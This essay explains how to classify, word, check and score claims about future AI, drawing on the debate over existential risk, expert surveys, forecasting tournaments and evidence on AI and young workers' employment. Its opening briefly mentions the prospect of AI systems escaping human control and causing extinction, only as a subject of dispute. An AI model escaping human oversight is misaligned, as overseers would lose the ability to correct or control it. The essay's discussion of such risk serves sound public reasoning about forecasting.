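# Making and Judging Claims About Future AI Capabilities and Harms

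## What makes a claim about future AI speculative

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made bold predictions since the field began, many of them about machines that nobody has built. These are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can, or superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability in most domains. Some people expect such systems to supply clean energy and solve most other problems. Others expect them to escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction, a danger usually called existential risk. A third group considers both prospects remote and thinks discussing them wastes attention.

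Claims about future AI reach lawmakers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI training. The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in their literature review *AI going rogue?* that the President of the European Commission repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 partly covered models that did not exist yet.

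A claim about future AI is speculative when it goes beyond what present evidence can establish. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of such speculation, defines speculation as "conceptualizing beyond the factual" by combining imagination with extrapolation from what people already know. Warnings, promises and denials can all be speculative, and calling them speculative does not mean they are false or unlikely. For example, it may be a matter of record that a model passed a certain test last month, but the claim that its successor will run a laboratory in five years is speculative, however good the argument for it.

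### Four kinds of claim

Much of the quarrelling in this field starts when a listener takes one kind of claim for another.

- A possibility claim asserts that something could happen, without saying how likely it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making an assumption "that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, quotes the passage in order to attack it.
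- A scenario describes one course that events might take. Seth Lazar, a philosopher writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sketches three for AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Agents might stall for years because they are unreliable, or learn to use a computer about as well as a competent person, or surpass people in every respect. He does not claim that the list is complete.
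- A conditional forecast asserts what follows if a stated condition holds. One example, which Bareis and colleagues take from the researcher Alexey Turchin, is that human-level AI will pose an existential risk as soon as somebody creates it. A reader can accept this and still doubt that anybody ever will.
- An unconditional forecast asserts what will happen, or how probable it is, with no "if" attached. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The forecast may carry a probability: in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

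The four kinds of claim fail in different ways. To refute a possibility claim, someone must show that the thing cannot happen, and "can" is ambiguous. Nordmann separates physical possibility (the laws of nature do not forbid it) from technical possibility (people can build it), and complains that enthusiasts treat the first as if it were the second. A scenario may be incoherent or leave out something important, but it is not wrong merely because events went another way. A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes about, while an unconditional forecast with a date can be tested no later than that date.

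Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one takes a further number, the probability of the condition. Suppose a speaker gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by some date, and gives disaster a 30% chance if it does arrive. The probability of disaster by that route is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. In general, for a disaster D and a condition A:

P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A) + P(not A) × P(D given not A)

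The last term covers disasters that don't require human-level AI. If the speaker puts that term at zero, quoting the 30% without its condition gives a figure five times the speaker's actual estimate.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In the narrow sense, risk means that people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. An insurer who prices fire cover from thousands of past fires is dealing with risk, and can use the standard formula that Bareis and colleagues cite, loss times probability. Under uncertainty, the outcomes may be clear, but nobody has a solid basis for estimating the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, on the model that connects causes to effects, or on the probabilities. Existential risk from AI falls under deep uncertainty, despite its name. Bareis and colleagues doubt that argument can even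 reduce the possible futures to a manageable number of scenarios, and think that people can judge them only as more or less plausible.

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 8 of 100 comparable dams failed within fifty years, 8% is a sensible first estimate for the next dam. With AI, it is hard to say which past events are comparable. Human-level AI might count as another general-purpose technology, a new class of weapon, or the arrival of a more capable species. These groupings suggest very different rates, and some contain only a handful of cases.

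Without a usable base rate, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a poll of experts about an unprecedented development collects personal opinions, whereas the probability of heads on a coin rests on observed frequencies. They consider it false precision to treat the two alike. They are right that a survey is not a measurement, but personal probabilities can still be better or worse. One test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if the event follows on about seventy of them. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and good calibration on next year's elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting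 the year 2100.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

Philosophers debated whether this kind of speculation was legitimate nearly two decades ago, in discussions of nanotechnology. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, was writing about claims that molecular engineering would enhance humans by giving them unlimited lifespans or direct links between minds and machines. He objected to a habit of reasoning he called the "if and then", in which a sentence starts with a possible development, treats it as something that will happen, and ends with a consequence that demands attention now.

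Nordmann gives the example of immortality. It is legitimate to argue that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the shortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder. He also gives an example about machine intelligence, a proposal to rewrite criminal codes so that machines can bear responsibility.

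He also describes how the "if" gets lost. One way is extrapolation. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and that a similar rate of progress, an assumption the minutes neither defended nor questioned, might give the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann reads Bostrom's remark about 2050 as an argument of this kind, in which everybody must take human-level AI seriously because nobody can show that it is impossible. He argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to thought-reading machines overlook deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods.

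He accepted some conditionals. "If current global warming trends continue, The Netherlands will be submerged" passes his test because it led people to ask whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it.

Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, argued in a 2008 reply that confining ethics to futures that are not too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called the issue of speculation a red herring, because what matters is that people pursue what is most valuable. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports preparing for a sufficiently severe outcome even when it is highly unlikely.

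Nordmann and Roache disagree about how to use probability. Nordmann wants credibility to work as a filter, so that only believable futures come up for ethical discussion. Roache weighs probability together with the stakes, so a large stake can make up for a low probability. A filter needs somebody who knows in advance which futures are incredible, and Nordmann's own judgment now looks doubtful. He said human-level AI by 2050 "remains incredible", but Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds it hard to put any confident upper bound on what present methods will achieve. Bostrom has not been proved right either, since 2050 is still some way off. Müller and Spielkamp object to weighing because even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by virtually endless future generations, outranks every present concern, regardless of where the 1% came from.

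Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a middle position that seems the most workable. He accepts speculation about new technology as long as the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge it is based on, but he would call the result exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

### The same objections, made about AI

The AI debate repeats nearly every point of the earlier dispute over nanotechnology, and Bareis and colleagues use Nordmann's phrase to describe it. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and off-topic papers, they kept 81, and at least two of the three authors read each one.

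Their first charge is hype. Words such as "rogue" and "apocalyptic" attract attention, and companies that build AI can use talk of its terrifying power to raise their value. They add that numerical estimates make guesses look objective. The second charge is neglect. Attention is limited, so focusing on a distant catastrophe takes attention away from present problems, such as the concentration of power in a few firms or the policing of vulnerable groups. The third is technological determinism, the belief that a technology develops on its own and determines its own effects. Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics on which any advanced system would depend.

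The last finding is the most useful because it identifies a problem that an author can fix. But the review mostly reports its findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion" of papers, without counts, and it acknowledges that work outside peer-reviewed journals dominates the debate. Also, a paper that ignores chip supply leaves its forecast unsupported, but that doesn't make the forecast improbable.

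Claims about future technology do not have to be deterministic. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar concedes that early writers on the internet were wrong to infer that technology would trap people in echo chambers just because it conceivably could. He proposes asking which features of a system make good or bad outcomes more likely in a given society, and staying within a "technological horizon" of futures that present knowledge can help us understand.

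The neglect charge is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and they remained aware of present harms after seeing apocalyptic headlines. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concluded that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. This answers the charge as it applies to public concern. The experiments did not measure how ethicists spend their working hours, which was Nordmann's worry, or how regulators spend theirs, which was the worry of Bareis and colleagues.

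The evidence on money and policy is thinner. Müller and Spielkamp note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but this doesn't show that anyone diverted the money from work on present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and find no evidence that talk of existential risk increased AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which takes a side in this debate.

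### Promises and denials

The word "speculative" applies to promises about AI as much as to warnings, though critics usually reserve it for warnings. Müller and Spielkamp quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that AI's benefits for the climate alone will far outweigh its energy costs. The second statement is an if-and-then of Nordmann's type. If AI produces large climate solutions, the energy may prove well spent, but Hassabis treats those solutions as already on their way, when only the energy use has happened so far.

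Denying that something will happen is also a forecast. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She was giving a low probability and a conditional forecast about the motives of a machine that does not exist. The *Washington Post*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, dismissed existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk", which describes the state of the evidence but not how likely the harm is. Nordmann called invasive enhancement technologies economically "doomed from the start". Bareis and colleagues conclude that AI catastrophes are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritize, which is more than a literature review can establish.

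One reason to hold warnings, promises and denials to the same norms is arithmetical. Giving an event a probability of 2% means giving its absence 98%, so evidence too weak to support the first figure is too weak to support the second. Another reason is that inaction also relies on a forecast. A government that faces the evidence dilemma must choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until harm may have occurred, and either choice relies on some view of the future. There is also a practical reason. If only people who warn must state their conditions and probabilities, readers can find mistakes in the warnings but not in the promises and denials.

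Applying the same standards to rival claims does not make them equally probable. Nordmann compares the demand that sceptics disprove claims about a remote future to the creationist argument that evolution is just another unproven theory because it lacks absolute proof. Evolutionary biologists and creationists are both asked for evidence, but only the biologists can provide it.

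## Writing a forecast that can be checked, and scoring it

A forecast is checkable when people who disagree about it today could agree later on whether it came true. Many public statements about AI fail this test because the speaker left out a detail that would have taken one more sentence to supply. A complete forecast has six parts:

- An event that a stranger would recognise. "AI will transform mathematics" does not describe one. "An AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad", a yearly contest for school pupils, does.
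- A measure, down to the particular release of the figures. In December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for jobs added in October from 165,000 to 144,000. A forecast of "at least 150,000" would have been right on the first figure and wrong on the second.
- A date by which the event must have happened. "Within five years" works only if the statement itself carries a date.
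- A condition, if the forecaster is assuming one. If the condition fails, the forecast is void and nobody scores it.
- A probability. Someone who says only that a thing "could" happen can take the credit if it does and loses nothing if it doesn't.
- A judge, which may be a person, a panel or an official statistic.

A forecasting question can name a judge to settle it when there is no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a 2022 tournament whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but participants had to predict Bostrom's standards as well as what AI would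 be able to do.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,714 of the researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would become feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

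An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If respondents took both definitions literally, the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured employers installing the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

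The 2016 survey in the same series, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found this gap. It surveyed 352 researchers, whose average forecast was 45 years (2061) for machines outperforming people at every task and 122 years for full automation of labour.

A smaller change of wording also changed the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in roughly 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in roughly 2057. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so the researchers weighted them equally to get the date of 2047.

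Readers misread questions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey instructions were "Think feasibility, not adoption". Anyone who quotes one of these dates should quote the question too. But better wording would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

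### Rewriting a warning about jobs

In a May 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). This is the reporters' paraphrase, so the first step in turning the warning into a forecast that can be checked would be to ask Amodei for his own wording.

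The warning combines two events that need separate forecasts. Entry-level office jobs could halve without general unemployment reaching 10%, because young office workers are a small part of the workforce. A banking crisis unrelated to AI could also push unemployment to 10%.

Unemployment is the easier of the two to measure, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a rate every month. In the same interview Amodei imagined an economy in which "20% of people don't have jobs", which is a different quantity, because the official rate leaves out people who are not looking for work. "Entry-level white-collar jobs" needs a stand-in, which could be the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that a language model could take over or speed up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates figures of this kind every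 month. "Half" also needs a baseline, which could be the number of such jobs in May 2025 or the number that would have existed without AI, though only the first can be counted.

Axios published the interview on 28 May 2025, so the outer deadline is 28 May 2030. Amodei presumably meant his figures to describe what would happen if governments and companies did little, since he said he was speaking out so that they would prepare, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue. He also predicted that AI would cause the job losses, but employment statistics cannot show what caused them. A forecaster can leave out the cause, which slightly changes the claim, or appoint people to decide whether AI was responsible.

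The reported warning has no probability, and only Amodei can supply one. A reader who fills in 50% because he sounded confident has made a new forecast and put Amodei's name on it. With the numbers left open, the result might read:

- If no US federal law restricting the replacement of workers by AI takes effect before 28 May 2030, there is an X% chance that the Bureau of Labor Statistics will by then have reported unemployment of at least 10.0%, on first release, for three months in a row.
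- On the same condition, there is a Y% chance that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, in Stanford's payroll data, will by then have fallen to half its May 2025 level or lower.
- If either event happens, three labour economists whom both sides choose now will decide by majority whether AI was the main cause.

Amodei might reject this version, since he might have meant job openings or a longer period. It is better to argue about that now than in 2030.

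Nothing that happens by 2030 could refute the original claim, because it was worded with "could". The rewritten forecasts can turn out wrong, though how badly depends on X and Y. Unemployment never reaching 10% would count heavily against a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance of doing so, and hardly at all against one who gave it a 10% chance.

Anthropic's economists have since published *What will our economic future look like?*, which lets readers enter their own assumptions about AI capabilities and see the resulting projections from a model of the US economy. In the most extreme scenario, which probably requires AI systems that improve themselves, overall unemployment rises to 11.9% by 2030. That figure is within Amodei's range, but the economists don't assign the scenario a probability. They think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New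 research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

### What the employment data show so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. It would have to rise six percentage points to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. A shrinking workforce explains much of the fall, and the Straits Times' report describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

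The best evidence for a narrower version of the warning comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The study found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

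The gap was 15% in July 2025. If it kept widening at the same pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, so even on this measure the widening would have to accelerate markedly to reach "half". Amodei does expect that acceleration, and Axios' reporters described the common view as gradual and then sudden change.

It is not clear how much of the gap AI has caused. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that exposed and unexposed occupations had started to diverge in some respects before generative AI spread, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than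 to assist them.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was entering the job market. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

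Both results can be true. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, Stanford's count of exposed jobs falls but the unemployment rate doesn't rise. Household surveys are also much smaller than payroll files, so they can miss a modest effect on a small group.

The European evidence is split as well. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) summarises two analyses. The ifo Institute in Germany found that full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states up to 2025 and did not find that AI had harmed young workers disproportionately. Between 2022 and 2025, the rate at which young people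 started new jobs fell from 17.9% to 15.9%, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2% to 8.9%. Eurofound counted everyone from 15 to 29 as young and sorted occupations by how much workers actually use AI, so the two analyses did not measure the same thing.

Garicano, in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, sees no signs yet of a job apocalypse. He bases this on the overall unemployment rate, which would barely change if hiring fell among 22-year-olds. The evidence to late 2026 is compatible with a much smaller version of Amodei's warning, limited to young people entering certain occupations. It does not yet support Amodei's figures, but most of the five years in his forecast are still to come.

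### The Brier score

Once an event has been settled, the forecast can be scored. The usual method is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Certainty earns 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, and a forecaster who always says 50% always gets 0.25. A record is the average over many forecasts.

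The square rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance is q but announces p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she announces, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction can only worsen her expected score.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and the experts 8.6%.

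| | Probability given | Score, as the event happened | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.0074 |

Both scores are very poor, but the experts' is better by about 0.12. If no AI system had won gold, the superforecasters' score would have been better by only about 0.007, so one question where the event happens outweighs about seventeen where it doesn't. Over a long series of questions with these same two forecasts, the groups would tie if the event happened about one time in eighteen (5.45%, halfway between the two probabilities). If it happened less often, the superforecasters would score better. A single result cannot show whether the true frequency was above or below 5.45%.

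### Too slow and too fast

Language models also improved faster than people expected on the institute's other AI questions, which covered three benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across these three questions and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The four questions together are better evidence than the Olympiad alone, but they are not independent. Whatever made language models improve so quickly affected all four, so the experts may have been credited four times for one correct judgment.

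The participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

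The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. A reader with several forecasts of the same event is usually better off using their median than the most persuasively argued one.

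The institute has since set up a standing panel that repeatedly collects experts' forecasts of AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to raise estimates of future benchmark scores, but it doesn't justify the same adjustment to unemployment estimates, because unemployment also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology and what they do with the savings.

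Predictions about AI's effect on jobs have tended to be premature. Garicano traces Sam Altman's warnings of mass job losses back to at least 2015, and Fairlie and Wu note that Altman expected more displacement by now. They also quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the graduating class of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu's figures for that summer show no such spike. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have AI that could effectively serve as a mid-level engineer. He gave a date and a rough probability, but "effectively" is vague enough that both sides could claim they were right.

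These examples are hand-picked remarks by famous people, so they cannot show how often forecasts about jobs predict change too soon. In a tournament, the organisers fix the questions in advance and count every answer, including those nobody remembers.

Even professionals' short-term forecasts can be wrong. When Reuters polled economists on how many jobs the US would add in November 2026, their answers ranged from 50,000 to 210,000, but the country lost 6,000 jobs.

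### Giving reasons and recording changes

A probability published without reasons can only be scored at the end, but reasons can be checked sooner. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes an essay by Peter McCrory, who runs Anthropic's economic research and sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. McCrory's explanation is that AI remains uneven. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude, Anthropic's model, handles every task. Amodei's reasoning is the opposite, as he has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". If that were already true, unemployment should be rising faster among workers whose tasks Claude automates than among other workers, but McCrory reports that it isn't. This doesn't settle what will happen by 2030, but it tests one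 of Amodei's reasons years before the deadline.

McCrory's own forecast also needs some changes to make it easier to check. In July 2026 he predicted that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year. The forecast has a date, and the June rate of 4.2% provides a baseline. But "noticeably" has no threshold, and because the forecast covers only rises caused by AI, it could still be counted as correct after a large rise if McCrory attributed that rise to something else. Giving a probability that the rate will exceed 4.7% in June 2027 would fix most of these problems.

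People should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, but they should keep the old ones visible. By Lichtenberg's account, Amodei repeated his warning in a January 2026 essay and softened it in May, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. He may have had good reasons for each change. But without a record of the old probability, the new one and what changed his mind, admirers and critics can later quote whichever version suits them.

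Brynjolfsson and colleagues show how to record a change of method. Earlier versions of their study led with a statistical estimate that adjusted for events at individual firms. This gave a relative decline of 13% on data to July 2025 and 16% on data to September. The 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison of headcounts, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. They explain the switch and recalculate the July 2025 figure by the new method. A reader who saw only the headline figures would think the decline had grown from 13% to 19%, but two of those six percentage points come from the change of method.

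Scoring also has to account for revisions, or forecasters could score well by waiting until the last day, when the outcome is obvious. One solution is to weight each probability's score by how long the probability stood. Suppose a forecaster says 10% for 300 days, moves to 90% for the next 65, and then the event happens. Her last forecast alone would score 0.01. The weighted score is (300 × 0.81 + 65 × 0.01) ÷ 365, or about 0.67, because she spent most of the period at 10%.

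### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about jobs can change the outcome it predicts, because employers, students and governments may act on it. A forecast is self-defeating if people who hear it prevent the event, and self-fulfilling if they help bring it about.

Amodei wants his forecast to help prevent what it predicts. He told Axios that workers are already "a little bit better off" if the warning reaches them. As an invented example, suppose mass unemployment has a 40% chance if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they prepare. If there is a 20% chance that they will prepare, the overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%, or 34%. If a prominent executive publishes that honest estimate and this raises the chance that governments prepare to 70%, the estimate becomes wrong, because the overall probability falls to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%,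 or 19%.

The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing the 40% and the 10% separately. Neither depends on how many people take the warning seriously. The pair is also more useful to a government, because it shows how much preparation would help. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers can learn little from a bare 20% chance about whether their actions would change it. But only one of the two conditions will come about, so the other forecast can't be scored.

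The same warning could also help cause what it predicts. Axios disclosed that its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they get approval to fill it. Its reporters added that executives everywhere were discussing whether to pause job listings until they knew what AI could do. That claim rests on private conversations that nobody else can check, but the mechanism is plausible. If enough employers hold off on hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, entry-level jobs will disappear before any AI system can do them.

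The payroll data cannot rule this out, because hiring would fall whether employers were already replacing juniors with AI or only waiting to do so. The declines are largest where people already use AI to automate tasks, which suggests that actual use matters, but employers who were only waiting would also stop filling those jobs first. Employers' stated motives aren't much help. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, thinks that firms have used AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs.

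A forecaster can also excuse a wrong forecast by claiming it was self-defeating. If unemployment is still 4% in 2030, anyone who predicted 20% can say that the warning worked. That defence is worth considering only if the forecaster named the preventive measures in advance and somebody then took them. Amodei has named several, including wage insurance, a universal basic income and the tax on AI companies' revenue, so readers will be able to check whether the United States adopted any of them.

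## Testing a claim against known facts

Known facts can rule out some claims about the future, but they rarely prove the rest. Suppose someone claims that by 2030 somebody will repeat the training of Grok 4, a language model from xAI, on a single chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that the original training took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need roughly 16,000 years. The claim is false unless one of these figures is wildly wrong. The same calculation doesn't rule out the weaker claim that somebody will train a model *as good as* Grok 4 on one chip, because a better training method might need far fewer operations, and nobody knows how many fewer.

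### Verified, refuted or merely articulated

The philosopher Gregor Betz developed a vocabulary for such verdicts in climate research, where scientists often cannot calculate reliable probabilities. In *What's the worst case?* (2010) he argued that they should distinguish different types of possibility. On his account, an outcome that somebody has described can have one of three standings:

- It is verified if somebody has shown that it is consistent with what people know.
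- It is refuted if somebody has shown that it is inconsistent with what people know.
- It is merely articulated if nobody has shown either.

The word "verified" is slightly misleading, because verifying a possibility shows only that it fits present knowledge, and the outcome may never happen. Betz explains this in a later chapter, *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016). Refuting a possibility shows that the outcome will not happen, if present knowledge is right. A future gold-medal score by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a verified possibility, because AI systems have already achieved one. The claims that superintelligence will cure most diseases and that it will kill everybody both seem to be merely articulated.

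The third standing solves a problem that Betz described in *Varieties of Possibility* (2009). Scientists may leave out serious dangers if they report only the outcomes they have shown to be possible, but they would have to include many idle fantasies if they reported everything that nobody has refuted. A separate label for merely articulated outcomes lets them mention a danger without claiming to have shown that it is possible.

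Verifying that an outcome is possible is hard. Katzav (2023) points out in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* that Betz requires the outcome to be consistent with everything people know. One way to show this is to derive the outcome from known truths, but computer models usually can't do that because they contain simplifications their builders know to be false. Economic models have the same limitation, so the Anthropic projection in which US unemployment reaches 11.9% does not by itself verify that AI could cause such a rise. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, during the pandemic, which verifies that it can get that high but not that AI could be the cause.

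Katzav thinks Betz asks too much. He examines research on whether tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse one after another and add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Climate scientists were willing to call this possible without checking it against everything they knew. Katzav defines an outcome as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how the relevant part of the world basically works. He defends this definition again in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025).

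These definitions lead to different conclusions about AI. A common and much weaker definition, which Katzav rejects, counts something as possible as long as nobody knows it to be false. "AI could cause human extinction" and "AI could make everybody immortal" both easily meet that definition, but neither has been shown to be possible by Betz's standard. Katzav's standard seems the most useful because, as he explains, meeting it involves showing how something like the known laws or mechanisms could bring the outcome about. Someone who says that AI could cause extinction has to describe how it could happen, and a critic can then dispute a particular step.

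Some philosophers prefer to keep using probabilities. *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* argues that speaking only of possibilities conflicts with successful scientific practice and leaves scientists unable to correct for known biases. This objection is weaker for superintelligence, where there are no successful forecasts to learn from, but it applies to next year's chip sales, for which forecasters have a record.

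### Mistakes about what is possible

People also draw wrong conclusions from a claim's standing. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) gives several examples from outside AI.

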